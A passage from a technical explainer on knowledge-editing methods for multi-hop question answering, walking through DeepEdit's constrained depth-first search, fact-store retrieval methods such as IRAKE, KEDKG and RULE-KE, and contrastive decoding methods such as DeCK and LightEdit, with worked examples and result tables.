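    chain ← take the top item off the stack
    if chain ends with an answer: return that answer
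    if chain has r steps: discard it and go to the next item
    g ← the model's next step, given q and chain, at temperature 0
    facts ← the N facts in F closest in meaning to g
    valid ← the candidates among g and facts that pass all four tests
    if g is in valid: put chain + g on the stack
    for each fact f in valid, from least to most similar to g:
        put chain + f on the stack
return "no answer found"
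```

The program adds the model's step first and the most similar valid fact last, so that fact ends up on top. The search is depth-first because it always extends the newest chain, going deeper before it tries alternatives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searching over reasoning steps was not new. An earlier method, Tree of Thoughts, also used depth-first search, but DeepEdit uses the search to enforce constraints concerning new facts.

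### The question about *1984*, step by step

Suppose the store holds three edited facts: George Orwell died in Bucharest, Bucharest is in North America, and Berlin is in Asia. Let $N = 3$, so that every fact is a candidate in every iteration. The question is again "The writer of the novel 1984 died in which continent?" The model's steps in this table are plausible inventions, and the verdicts assume that the verifiers make no mistakes:

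| Iteration | Model's own step | Orwell died in Bucharest | Bucharest is in North America | Berlin is in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The writer of *1984* is George Orwell": **kept** | Not coherent | Not coherent | Not coherent |
| 2 | "George Orwell died in London": not receptive | **Kept** | Not coherent | Not coherent |
| 3 | "Bucharest is in Europe": not receptive | Not concise | **Kept** | Not coherent |
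| 4 | "North America is the answer": **kept** | Not concise | Not concise | Not coherent |

Iteration 1 has no earlier step, so we assume that the coherence check compares each candidate with the question. Neither Orwell nor any of the cities appears in the question, so all three facts fail. The model's own step passes and supplies the name of the writer, which the store lacks. A verifier that can identify the author of *1984* might accept the Bucharest fact immediately. This would skip a step without harm, since the rest of the chain would be the same.

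The first conflict comes in iteration 2, when the model writes from its parametric knowledge that Orwell died in London, but the stored fact is that he died in Bucharest. The stored fact concerns the person in the previous step, agrees with the other edits and helps answer the question, so it replaces the model's step. "Bucharest is in North America" will be needed soon, but it isn't yet connected to the chain, which has only reached Orwell.

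In iteration 3, the model continues from a statement it did not write and puts Bucharest in Europe, which is true in the real world but contradicts the other edit. The program rejects that step and adds the North America fact. The Bucharest fact now fails because it is already in the chain. In iteration 4, the model draws the conclusion, and the search returns "North America" instead of the unedited answer, "Europe".

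The conciseness shortcut can fail at iteration 4. "George Orwell died in Bucharest" repeats the chain's second step but not its third, so a check against only the latest step would accept it. The sentence also contradicts nothing and shares the word "Bucharest" with the latest step. Only the pertinence check could then keep it from outranking the correct answer.

### In what sense this is decoding

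Like ordinary decoding, DeepEdit builds its text one choice at a time, but it chooses whole steps instead of tokens. Let $z_{<t}$ be the steps in the chain so far, $g_t$ the model's proposed step and $R_N(g_t)$ the $N$ closest edited facts. The candidates and the valid candidates are then

$$C_t = \{g_t\} \cup R_N(g_t), \qquad A_t = \{\, z \in C_t : z \text{ passes all four tests given } z_{<t} \,\}$$

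In token-level decoding, the set corresponding to $C_t$ is the whole vocabulary, and the model gives each token a probability. Here $C_t$ has only $N + 1$ members, which change with every step, and each candidate either passes or fails. Wang and colleagues chose this design so that the method needs only the text that a black-box model returns. The examples that teach the model the format separate the steps with "#", so the program can cut the text there.

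The term "decoding" is still somewhat loose here. The program doesn't interfere with the model's ordinary decoding within a step, so it cannot prevent a wrong word and can only reject the finished step. When an edited fact enters the chain, the program copies a sentence from the store, and the model may have given that sentence almost no chance of coming next. Someone could reasonably call this a program that edits the model's notes as it works. It resembles decoding in its timing, because each correction enters the text before the model writes the next part, so later steps can build on it.

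Temperature 0 helps because it makes the model's proposals nearly repeatable, so differences between chains come mostly from the facts and checks. Claude Fable 5 on AWS does not allow that setting. The search would still run there, but the model might propose a different step each time.

### The cost of searching

An obvious alternative is breadth-first search, which extends every valid chain by one step before it extends any chain by two. If each chain has $c$ valid continuations and the answer is $h$ steps away, the search may have to build

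$$c + c^2 + \cdots + c^h = O(c^h) \quad \text{for } c > 1$$

steps. Depth-first search needs only $h$ steps, or $O(h)$, if the candidate it tries first is right every time. With two valid continuations and four steps, that is 30 against 4. This is the best case, however. If the first choices keep leading nowhere, a depth-first search with full backtracking can also end up building every chain, so its worst case is $O(c^h)$ too.

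The best case seems to have been common in practice. On three-hop and four-hop questions with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 11.5 steps for breadth-first search and 3.9 for DeepEdit. MeLLo averaged 4.5 steps, but its text took about three times as long to generate as DeepEdit's because it also includes subquestions and retrieved facts.

However, a search that takes few steps can still take the wrong ones. Depth-first search saves work by following the candidate on top of the stack, and whether that candidate is a good one depends on the verifiers.

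### When the verifiers are wrong

Wang and colleagues tested the verifiers on 4,000 pairs of MQuAKE sentences that satisfied the constraints and 4,000 pairs whose sentences came from different test instances. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. Its last column shows the product of the four figures, to illustrate how errors could compound.

| Model used as verifier | Conciseness | Coherence | Receptiveness | Pertinence | All four correct, if independent |
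|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.3 | 77.9 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 86.7 | 68 |

If the errors are independent and verifiers misjudge valid and invalid candidates equally often, a valid candidate would pass all four checks 43% of the time with Llama 2 and 68% with GPT-3.5. Three in a row would all pass 8% and 31% of the time. DeepEdit answered more questions than that in the comparable test, 27.6% and 47.2%, so the errors must often coincide or do no harm.

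An error can be harmless. Suppose that in iteration 2 of the example, the verifier fails to detect the conflict between London and Bucharest and accepts the model's step. The Bucharest fact still ranks above that step, so the chain continues correctly. The system ends up with London only if it accepts the wrong step and also rejects the right fact.

The same ranking is a weakness when the chain needs a fact stored only in the model. In iteration 1, the correct step is the model's own, which ranks last, so if the verifiers wrongly pass "Berlin is in Asia", the chain starts with Berlin. A larger $N$ makes this more likely, because each extra fact is another chance for a mistake. Given the accuracies in the table, a fact that violates only coherence would get through about 12% of the time with Llama 2 and 6% with GPT-3.5. With three such facts, the chance that at least one gets through rises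 to about 32% and 18%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for facts irrelevant to the question, since the pertinence check should also filter out most of them. Wang and colleagues found that when the store held only edits that didn't affect the answer, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% with DeepEdit and 55.7% without any editing. Irrelevant facts therefore did little damage overall, at least with the better of the two verifiers.

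Nearly relevant facts are harder to judge, and the accuracy test may reveal little about how well a verifier handles them. Sentences from different test instances usually concern different people and places, so a verifier can often tell from the names alone that they are unrelated. During a search, however, the candidates are the facts closest in meaning to the model's step. Suppose the store also contained "George Orwell is a citizen of Japan". After the step that names Orwell as the writer, this fact is coherent, repeats nothing and contradicts nothing, and it even leads to a continent. Only the pertinence check can reject it, because the question asks where the writer died. GPT-3.5 scored lowest on pertinence.

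The invalid pairs also suit some constraints better than others. Two sentences about different subjects are a fair example of incoherence, but they don't normally repeat or contradict each other, so they would satisfy conciseness and receptiveness. Wang and colleagues don't explain how such pairs can serve as violations of those two constraints. This omission matters a good deal for receptiveness, which is supposed to keep outdated knowledge out of the chain.

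A more basic gap is that none of the four tests checks whether a step follows from the steps before it. After "Bucharest is in North America", the model could write "Europe is the answer", which is new and related to the previous step. The verifier may not flag it as contradicting an edited fact, because it doesn't mention Bucharest. Most models would presumably draw the correct answer from the chain, but the constraints don't require them to.

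Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and current ones should be much better at comparing two short sentences. An editor could also use a stronger model for the checks than for the reasoning steps. Either change would lower the error rates, but a reasoning chain would still depend on several checks at every step.

### What backtracking can repair

When a check fails, the search may be able to backtrack. In an appendix that compares DeepEdit with MeLLo, Wang and colleagues describe backtracking as fault tolerance that can make up for a mistake at any step. According to their project page, the program stores all the candidates that pass the local checks and, if a chain fails to produce an answer, takes another from the stack. In the main text of the later version, however, the search stops at the first answer it finds.

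These descriptions are compatible only if "fault tolerance" has a narrow meaning. For example, in the loop that the conciseness shortcut allows in iteration 4, the Bucharest fact enters the chain again and outranks the correct answer. The chain now has four steps. The next step will probably repeat the fact about North America, so the chain reaches the five-step limit without an answer. Backtracking then repairs the mistake, because the program discards the chain and returns to the stack, where "North America is the answer" is still available.

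Suppose the Japanese citizenship takes the place of Orwell's death. The model adds that Japan is in Asia and concludes that the answer is Asia. The step limit detects only chains that don't finish, and this one does, so the program doesn't go back. It returns "Asia", even though the correct fact may still be on the stack.

The step counts suggest that backtracking was rare. Answering a three-hop or four-hop question takes at least three or four facts, unless the model skips one, and DeepEdit averaged 3.9 steps with Llama 2 7B, which leaves few steps for abandoned chains. The five-step limit is also tight for four-hop questions. If the line that states the answer counts as a step, these questions use all five, and a single detour makes the chain fail.

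To catch a wrong answer at the end of a complete chain, the program would have to keep searching after completing that chain and compare the answers from different chains. This would remove much of its efficiency advantage over breadth-first search, and it would help only if the right fact had passed the checks and was still on the stack.

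## How is the right fact found among many, and what happens when it is not?

DeepEdit's checks can only choose among the candidates they receive, so an edit that the search of the fact store misses has no effect.

### Searching by meaning

MeLLo and DeepEdit both search by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent what sentences mean. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

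$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "George Orwell died in London" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), "George Orwell died in Bucharest" has (0.6, 0.8) and "Berlin is in Asia" has (−0.6, 0.8). The London sentence has a cosine of 0.96 with the Bucharest fact and 0 with the Berlin fact, so the Bucharest fact ranks first.

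Suppose the search returns three facts and the Bucharest fact ranks fourth. It cannot enter the chain at this step, and the receptiveness check never compares it with the model's own step, "George Orwell died in London". That step passes, and the chain probably ends in Europe.

The risk of missing an edit grows with the number of edits a question needs. If the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each edit, it has only a 66% chance of finding all the edits for a question that needs four.

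### What a larger store does

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of store size on MQuAKE-2002, a set of 2,002 questions from which they had removed those with contradictory edits. In one condition the store held the edits for 100 questions, and in the other it held the edits for all of them. At an average of 2.2 edits per question, that is roughly 220 facts against 4,400. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

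| Model | MeLLo, 100 questions' edits | MeLLo, all edits | DeepEdit, 100 questions' edits | DeepEdit, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.1 | 11.8 | 29.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.2 | 25.1 | 60.1 | 53.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 54.8 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that relevant facts are harder to find in a larger store. As a rough illustration, suppose each irrelevant fact has a one in a thousand chance of lying closer to the model's step than the right fact does. On average, 0.2 facts would then rank ahead of the right one in the small store and 4.4 in the large store. A search that returns the three closest facts would almost always include the right one in the small store, but less than a fifth of the time in the large one. The real odds must be better than this, because GPT-3.5 answered 53.7% of the questions.

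With a larger store of facts, Llama 2 loses more than half its score and GPT-3.5 only about a tenth. A likely reason is that the larger store also supplies more nearly relevant facts. The verifiers have to reject these, and Llama 2 makes more mistakes as a verifier. Missed facts don't explain the difference, because both models search the same facts with the same BERT embeddings.

GPT-3.5's small loss may not be typical. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, reran DeepEdit on the same questions with GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model. Its score fell from 34.6% to 20.5% despite a more lenient test. They counted a case as correct if the model correctly answered any of three wordings, while Wang and colleagues tested only one.

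Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted only 23,540 tokens in a complete fact store from these tests. A current model could take the whole store in its prompt, so no separate search would be needed. The model would then have to pick out the right fact itself, and extra text can make that harder. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, either about 4 or about 34 statements retrieved from a longer list. Accuracy was 45% with the shorter selection and 32% with the longer one, although both always included the statement with the right answer.

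### When the question and the fact do not line up

Methods such as MeLLo search for edits using subquestions, so they depend on how the model breaks up the question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call it "edit skipping" when the breakdown bypasses a relevant edit. This can happen when a subquestion is too coarse. For example, "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" is a poor match for an edit about who the president is, even though that edit changes the answer. A subquestion can also be too fine. In one test, an edit in the store placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the model generated the subquestion "Which state is Los Angeles located in?" and continued from its parametric knowledge.

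A method can retrieve the right fact and still fail to apply the edit. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is which country the sport of Tyronn Lue, a former basketball player, comes from. The store contains the invented fact that Lue plays the position of flanker. MeLLo retrieved this fact, but the model had already answered "basketball" and found no contradiction between a sport and a position, so it kept its answer and finished with the United States. DeepEdit added the flanker fact to the chain as a step, went on to cricket, and reached the Netherlands, the correct answer under the edits.

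Liu, Zhu and colleagues' remedy, IRAKE, searches the store before the model breaks up the question:

1. The program finds the three stored facts closest to the whole question.
2. The frozen model picks the one that would help most with the first step, or none.
3. The program shows the model a question that this fact answers, such as "Which continent is Los Angeles located in?", but not the fact itself. It also adds the worked solution of a similar question, if its library of 500 solved examples contains one.
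4. The model writes a subquestion with this guidance, and a second, stricter search looks for an edited fact that answers it. If there is none, the model answers from its parametric knowledge.
5. The model rewrites the original question with the new answer filled in, and the process repeats.

Guidance can also mislead the model. In one example, a stored fact about the composer of *Danse Russe* led the model to generate a question about who wrote *Danse Macabre*, when the relevant edit concerned the country where *Danse Macabre* was created. IRAKE therefore saves an unguided alternative at each guided step. If the chain reaches an answer without finding another edit, the program goes back and tries that alternative.

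With Llama 3 8B and all edits in the store, IRAKE answered 55.2% of the MQuAKE-2002 questions, compared with 17.8% for DeepEdit. IRAKE's score fell to 42.1% without guidance from stored facts and to 54.1% without backtracking, so searching first helps more than backtracking. Showing the model the edited facts instead of the matching questions lowered the score to 50.2%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that invented facts confuse the model while it is still planning.

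Raising the number of facts in the first search from one to five increased the share of needed edits that the search found from 46.7% to 67.5%. But the accuracy of the model's choice among those facts fell from 86.3% to 75.9%. Final accuracy was highest with three facts.

### When an unrelated fact comes back

When no edit concerns a hop, even the closest fact is irrelevant. In an example from Jung and colleagues, the question is who created Microsoft's ASP.NET MVC Framework. The search returned an edited fact that puts the headquarters of the charity WaterAid in the Netherlands, and RECIPE, an earlier retrieval-based method, answered "Netherlands".

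This mistake is not rare. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) gave five open models a prompt containing an edited fact and asked about a different subject with the same relation. They used only questions that the models answered correctly without the edited fact. The models gave the edited fact's answer in 5% to 24% of cases.

LightEdit, the method that Jung and colleagues propose, filters the search results with a trained selector. An ordinary embedding search first finds the five closest facts. The selector then takes the question together with one fact at a time and computes a relevance score:

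$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is a vector that XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, produces from the question and fact $i$ together. $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned in training. Facts that score above 0.5 go into the prompt. If none does, the unedited model receives only the question. Because the selector processes both texts together, it can compare them in more detail than a search that embeds each separately. It is also slower, so it checks only five facts.

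Jung and colleagues trained the selector on 1,000 examples drawn from three question sets. On new examples, it was right 100% of the time for zsRE, 96% for RIPE (a set based on ripple effects) and 83% for CounterFact. It mainly helps locality, which fell from 0.997 to 0.461 on zsRE when they removed the selector. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 edits hardly changed the results. On UniEdit, a broader set not used in training, locality was 92%.

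These tests use single questions, each about an edit, a rewording of that edit, or something unrelated. LightEdit doesn't split a question into parts, so it has no step for finding that a question about *1984* depends on where Orwell died.

### A second edit to the same fact

Facts can change more than once. *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the next Olympic host, which changes from Tokyo to Paris and later to Los Angeles. If the store keeps both edits, a search is likely to return both, since both are about the next host.

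Poikarayil and colleagues tested how much an older version of a fact reduces accuracy. Each of their 74 prompts contained four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models they tested answered every question correctly. When an older version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B, and every error was the older answer. For instance, both models could name Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* when the prompt contained only the newest statement about it, but could switch to Pierre Beaumarchais when the older statement was there too. Beaumarchais is the real author, so parametric knowledge also favoured the old answer, and the experiment can't separate its influence from that of the older statement.

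Lu and colleagues' method, KEDKG, avoids the problem by deleting the older version. It stores edits in a knowledge graph, a network in which each triple is a labelled link between two entities. It extracts triples from the text of an edit and matches each entity to its Wikidata entry, so that "U.S." and "United States" become the same node. Before adding a new triple $(s, r, o^*_{\text{new}})$, it removes any stored triple with the same $s$ and $r$.

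A separately trained model first writes all the subquestions needed to answer a question, leaving blanks for answers it doesn't have yet. For each subquestion, one small classifier identifies the subject and another picks the matching relation from that subject's links in the graph. If there is no match, the frozen model answers.

With all edits from a 3,000-question set in the graph, KEDKG using Llama 2 7B answered 48.3% of the questions correctly. Without the deletion rule, it scored 41.1%. Replacing the relation classifier with ordinary embedding similarity had a larger effect, reducing the score to 16.8%. One relation can be worded in many ways, and embedding similarity is evidently a poor guide to which wordings mean the same thing.

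The deletion rule works only if a subject has one object for each relation. This holds for an Olympic host, but if the store already lists one sibling for Prince, adding another would delete the first. The rule also keeps whichever fact was added last, so an old report entered late would overwrite a newer one.

Deleting a fact also makes it impossible to answer questions about the past. The system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) instead records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid and which fact replaced it. An ordinary search returns only current facts. Zhao and Wu's results suggest that hiding old versions is worthwhile. When both versions stayed available, 53% of Qwen3-8B's answers about revised facts gave the old value, and retiring the old version raised accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Some deployed products don't handle this well. *Ground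 Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18 for Mem0 and 7 for Zep, two memory systems for AI agents, on the type of task that Poikarayil and colleagues used.

### Two edits that cannot both be true

Sometimes two edits contradict each other and neither is newer. Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, found that one test question came with an edit that K-pop originated in Turkey and another with an edit that it originated in Germany. KEDKG keeps whichever edit arrives last, so it gets the other question wrong.

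Deng and colleagues' method, CAPE-KG, stores unedited facts from a knowledge base in a base graph and gives each question an overlay graph containing only that question's edits. If the subject or relation of a subquestion appears in those edits, the program searches the overlay graph. Otherwise, it searches the base graph. When it can't confidently identify the entity, it uses a language model to choose one. If that also fails and the subquestion seems to concern an edit, the program puts the edited fact in the prompt.

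With GPT-3.5, CAPE-KG answered 79.8% of the questions when the system held one question's edits and 79.0% when it held all of them, while KEDKG fell from 68.0% to 49.1%. CAPE-KG's stability follows largely from its design, which gives each question access only to its own edits. This could suit a company that keeps separate facts for separate clients, provided the program can identify which client is asking. It doesn't help when two entries in the same overlay conflict, because the current edit again takes precedence. The comparison is also less even because the base layer supplies facts that other methods must get from the model.

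### Consequences that nobody stored

A search can't find a fact that isn't in the store. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Tom, who moves from Amazon to Twitter. The store records his new company, but a question about his boss can still get the answer "Jeff Bezos", because nobody has stored the change of boss.

Their method, RULE-KE, derives such facts in advance and adds them to the store. It first collects general rules from Wikidata with a rule-mining program, which also estimates how reliable each rule is. One rule is

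$$\text{head of state}(z_0, z_1) \wedge \text{wife}(z_1, z_2) \rightarrow \text{First Lady}(z_0, z_2)$$

For each edit, the program selects rules that contain a similar relation and keeps those whose similarity multiplied by reliability exceeds 0.8. Then it fills in the missing entities. If an edit makes Albert Einstein the US head of state, then $z_0$ is the United States and $z_1$ is Einstein. The program looks for Einstein's wife in the store, finds no edit, and queries the language model, which returns Elsa Einstein. It then adds an entry that Elsa Einstein is First Lady. A subquestion about the First Lady now has a direct match, so the method also helps with one kind of edit skipping.

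Cheng and colleagues built a question set, RKE-Eval, to test for such consequences. With GPT-3.5 and all edits stored, RULE-KE raised MeLLo's accuracy on it from 10.1% to 32.4%. The questions come from 17 rules of the kind RULE-KE uses, so they suit it well. On ordinary MQuAKE questions the gain was smaller, from 35.8% to 42.1%.

The extra entries make the store almost four times as large, and accuracy on questions without edits fell slightly. Deriving facts backwards is also difficult, because a rule may require the program to find a person from their nationality, which millions of people share.

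Some of the rules are themselves unreliable. One infers a person's native language from the official language of their country, and another infers nationality from birthplace. Both fail for many migrants. *ChainEdit* (2025), which applies similar rules to weight editing, gives an example in which changing Alice's father also makes the new father's spouse her mother, although the spouse could be her stepmother.

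A single real event can change many facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that knows about the reform also answers correctly about the individual wards (local units) affected by it. Writing each change into a store by hand would be slow, but a faulty rule for deriving the changes could add many errors at once.

### When the store is wrong

All these methods treat every entry in the store as correct. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the store contains entries stating that football was created in Brazil and that Brazil is in Africa. When asked for the continent of origin of the sport associated with Watford F.C., an English football club, KEDKG retrieved both entries and answered "Africa". The test scored this as correct because it measures agreement with the edits.

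A mistaken or malicious entry would produce the same result. DeepEdit's receptiveness check would reject a true step for contradicting the entry, just as it rejected "Bucharest is in Europe" in the question about *1984*. RULE-KE could derive further false facts from the entry. Jung and colleagues warn that selective editing could enable automated misinformation. None of these methods compares an entry with outside evidence, so whoever maintains a store has to check its entries and control who can add them.

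Sometimes the frozen model questions the fact it is given. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that when the store named Angri as the capital of the United Kingdom, a model might respond with the subquestion "Is Angri the correct capital of the United Kingdom?" GPT-4o mini questioned edits more often than Llama 3 8B and gave fewer correct answers, although it had selected more of the edits it needed. Such questioning is a failure in a test built on invented facts, but with a real store it might be the only sign that an entry is wrong.

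## How do methods that change token probabilities favour the new fact?

A model can have the right edited fact in its prompt and still write the old answer. Step-level constraints catch this only after the model has written a whole step. Token-level methods act sooner by making the new answer more likely each time the program picks a token.

### Comparing two runs of the same model

Most of these methods use contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token and favours tokens that are more likely in the first set than in the second. For an edit, the first set comes from the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the second from the same model without it. If the fact makes a token much more likely, that token probably belongs to the new answer.

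Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced this approach as context-aware decoding (CAD). In their example, a LLaMA model reads that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still puts the number of wins at two. CAD computes every token's logit with the supplied text, $s_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $s_{\text{without}}$. It then takes the next token from

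$$\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{without}}\big]$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ favours the supplied text more strongly. One test used NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which a random name replaces the right answer. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters gave the name in the document 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD at $\alpha = 1$.

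### DeCK and stubborn knowledge

*Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the contrast to edited facts in a method called DeCK. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a revised version at the ACL conference. They use the term "stubborn knowledge" for old facts that a model keeps giving even with the edit in its prompt, because it assigns too much probability to the old answer or too little to the new one.

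One of their examples is a question about the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. Champagnat was French, and the edit makes English the official language of France. Without the edit, Llama 2 7B gives "French" a logit of 19.266 and "English" 12.211. With the edit in the prompt, the logits are 17.578 and 17.062. The edit shrinks the old answer's lead from 7.055 to 0.516, but greedy decoding still picks "French".

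DeCK scores each token $v$ by

$$S(v) = \log P_{\text{with}}(v) - \gamma \log P_{\text{without}}(v)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the contrast. A log probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so logits are enough to compare two tokens. Leaving out an enhancement step that DeCK applies first, the lead of "English" over "French" is

$$(17.062 - 17.578) - \gamma\,(12.211 - 19.266) = -0.516 + 7.055\,\gamma$$

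"English" moves ahead once $\gamma$ exceeds $0.516 / 7.055 \approx 0.073$. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the value that worked best in the paper's tests, it leads by 0.895. CAD ranks tokens the same way, because dividing its expression by $1 + \alpha$ gives DeCK's expression with $\gamma = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 therefore matches a $\gamma$ of 0.2, and an $\alpha$ of 1 matches a $\gamma$ of 0.5.

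In general, the $\gamma$ needed is the old answer's lead with the edit divided by its lead without the edit. A small remaining lead can therefore still be hard to overturn. The table applies this formula to the Champagnat question and two others on which Llama 2 7B kept the old answer. The last question comes from *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to DeCK.

| Question | Old answer's logit, without → with edit | New answer's logit, without → with edit | $\gamma$ needed |
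|---|---|---|---|
| Official language of Champagnat's country | French: 19.266 → 17.578 | English: 12.211 → 17.062 | 0.07 |
| Continent where the band Blur comes from | Europe: 27.391 → 22.730 | Australia: 13.734 → 18.094 | 0.34 |
| Official language of Roberto Merhi's country | Spanish: 19.438 → 19.435 | Arabic: 17.435 → 18.141 | 0.65 |

With the edit, "Arabic" trails by only 1.294, much less than "Australia", but it needs the strongest contrast. The edit barely changed either logit in the "Arabic" case, so there is little difference between the two runs to amplify.

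Subtraction can also promote nonsense. A token that is almost impossible without the edit has a very negative $\log P_{\text{without}}$, which gives it a large bonus even if it is nearly as unlikely with the edit. DeCK therefore drops every token that fails a plausibility cutoff:

$$P_{\text{with}}(v) \ge \lambda \max_w P_{\text{with}}(w)$$

The paper does not give its value of $\lambda$. In the Champagnat case, "English" has about 60% of the probability of "French" and would pass most cutoffs. "Australia" has only about 1% of the probability of "Europe", so a cutoff of 0.1 would remove it before the contrast could help.

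The enhancement step is meant to prevent this. Before applying the cutoff, DeCK adds a relevance score to each token's logit, based on how similar the token is to the words of the edit and how often it occurs there. Llama 2 7B answered 85.4% of the 3,000 questions in MQuAKE-3K correctly with ordinary decoding, 89.1% with the contrast alone and 91.3% with both contrast and enhancement, so most of the gain came from the contrast.

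After choosing each token, the program adds it to both prompts. Otherwise, the two runs would soon be continuing different texts, and comparing their probabilities would mean little.

### What DeCK gains

Bi, Wang and colleagues added DeCK to IKE, an in-context editing method that shows the model worked examples along with the new facts. Each question came with only its own edits, so the search had nothing else to return. These are the percentages of correct answers, including those on a harder subset of MQuAKE:

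| Model | MQuAKE-3K, IKE | MQuAKE-3K, with DeCK | Hard subset, IKE | Hard subset, with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.4 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.8 | 84.6 | 55.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6 | 54.7 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 46.7 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

The abstract's "up to 219%" is the relative gain of Llama 3 8B on the hard subset, where accuracy rose by 31 percentage points.

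DeCK does not always replace the model's old answer with the new one. For Llama 2 7B, new answers that ranked second under IKE had an average rank of 1.6 with DeCK. At least 40% of them must therefore have moved into first place, but many may not have.

The gains shrink when the store holds the edits for all questions. In this setting, IKE with Llama 2 7B scored 20.7% on MQuAKE-3K, and DeCK raised this only to 22.4%. If the search returns the wrong fact, the contrast favours that fact. DeCK helped more with MeLLo, which searches again for each subquestion, raising its score from 32.6% to 43.1%.

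Accuracy depends heavily on $\gamma$. On MQuAKE-3K, Llama 2 13B scored 76.1% at $\gamma = 0.1$, 84.6% at 0.2 and 48.5% at 0.5, compared with 63.8% with no contrast. The main results use the value that did best on these same questions, so they may be somewhat too high. A $\gamma$ of 0.2 is also too weak for two of the three cases in the table of logits, at least without the enhancement step, and raising it enough to fix them would damage other answers.

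### LightEdit: a contrast at the first token only

Jung and colleagues combine LightEdit with a trained selector that filters the retrieved facts. LightEdit applies the contrast only to the first token of the answer, on the idea that this token largely determines the rest. Once a model has written "University", for example, it is unlikely to continue with "Illinois Institute of Technology".

For each selected fact, the model receives the subject and relation without the new object, and the program reads off the log probability of $x_o$, the first token of the old answer. It averages these values over the selected facts to get $\ell_{\text{prior}}$. With $C$ for the selected facts and $q$ for the question, the adjusted score of the first token $x_1$ is

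$$\log p'(x_1) = \log p(x_1 \mid C, q) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2$$

This formula favours the new fact when it is applied to all candidates for the first token, using each one's own probability without the new fact. Log probabilities are never positive, so subtracting a fraction of one raises a token's score, but it raises the score less for tokens that were already likely. A token that had a probability of 0.9 gains 0.02, while one that had 0.05 gains 0.60, so the old answer falls behind. Jung and colleagues describe this as suppressing the old answer's first token, but applying the formula to that token alone would help the old answer.

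The table gives scores after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B. LTE, one of the methods compared, fine-tunes the model to follow edits given in its prompt.

| Question set | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | LightEdit | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.997 |
| | LTE | 0.977 | 0.713 | 0.690 |
| | RECIPE | 0.923 | 0.916 | 0.975 |
| CounterFact | LightEdit | 0.997 | 0.814 | 0.978 |
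| | LTE | 0.975 | 0.856 | 0.795 |
| | RECIPE | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.611 |
| RIPE | LightEdit | 0.985 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| | LTE | 0.996 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| | RECIPE | 0.568 | 0.505 | 0.568 |

LightEdit has the highest average score on all three datasets. It trails LTE on reliability for zsRE and RIPE, and on generality for CounterFact. The gap in CounterFact generality is wider with GPT-J, where LightEdit scores 0.732 and LTE scores 0.877.

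Much of this performance comes from putting the selected facts in the prompt. With $\alpha = 0$, which turns off the decoding rule, reliability on zsRE is already 0.898 and generality on CounterFact 0.731. The rule raises them to about 0.95 and 0.82, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ they fall to 0.869 and 0.663, lower than with no rule. The rule's benefit also depends on the selector, without which the rule lowers zsRE reliability slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890.

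### PromptCD: contrasting two instructions

PromptCD keeps DeCK's score and cutoff but compares two runs with opposing instructions. One instruction encourages the desired behaviour, such as answering faithfully from the supplied text, and the other encourages the opposite, such as answering from parametric knowledge. With other pairs of instructions, PromptCD can make a model more truthful or more likely to refuse harmful requests.

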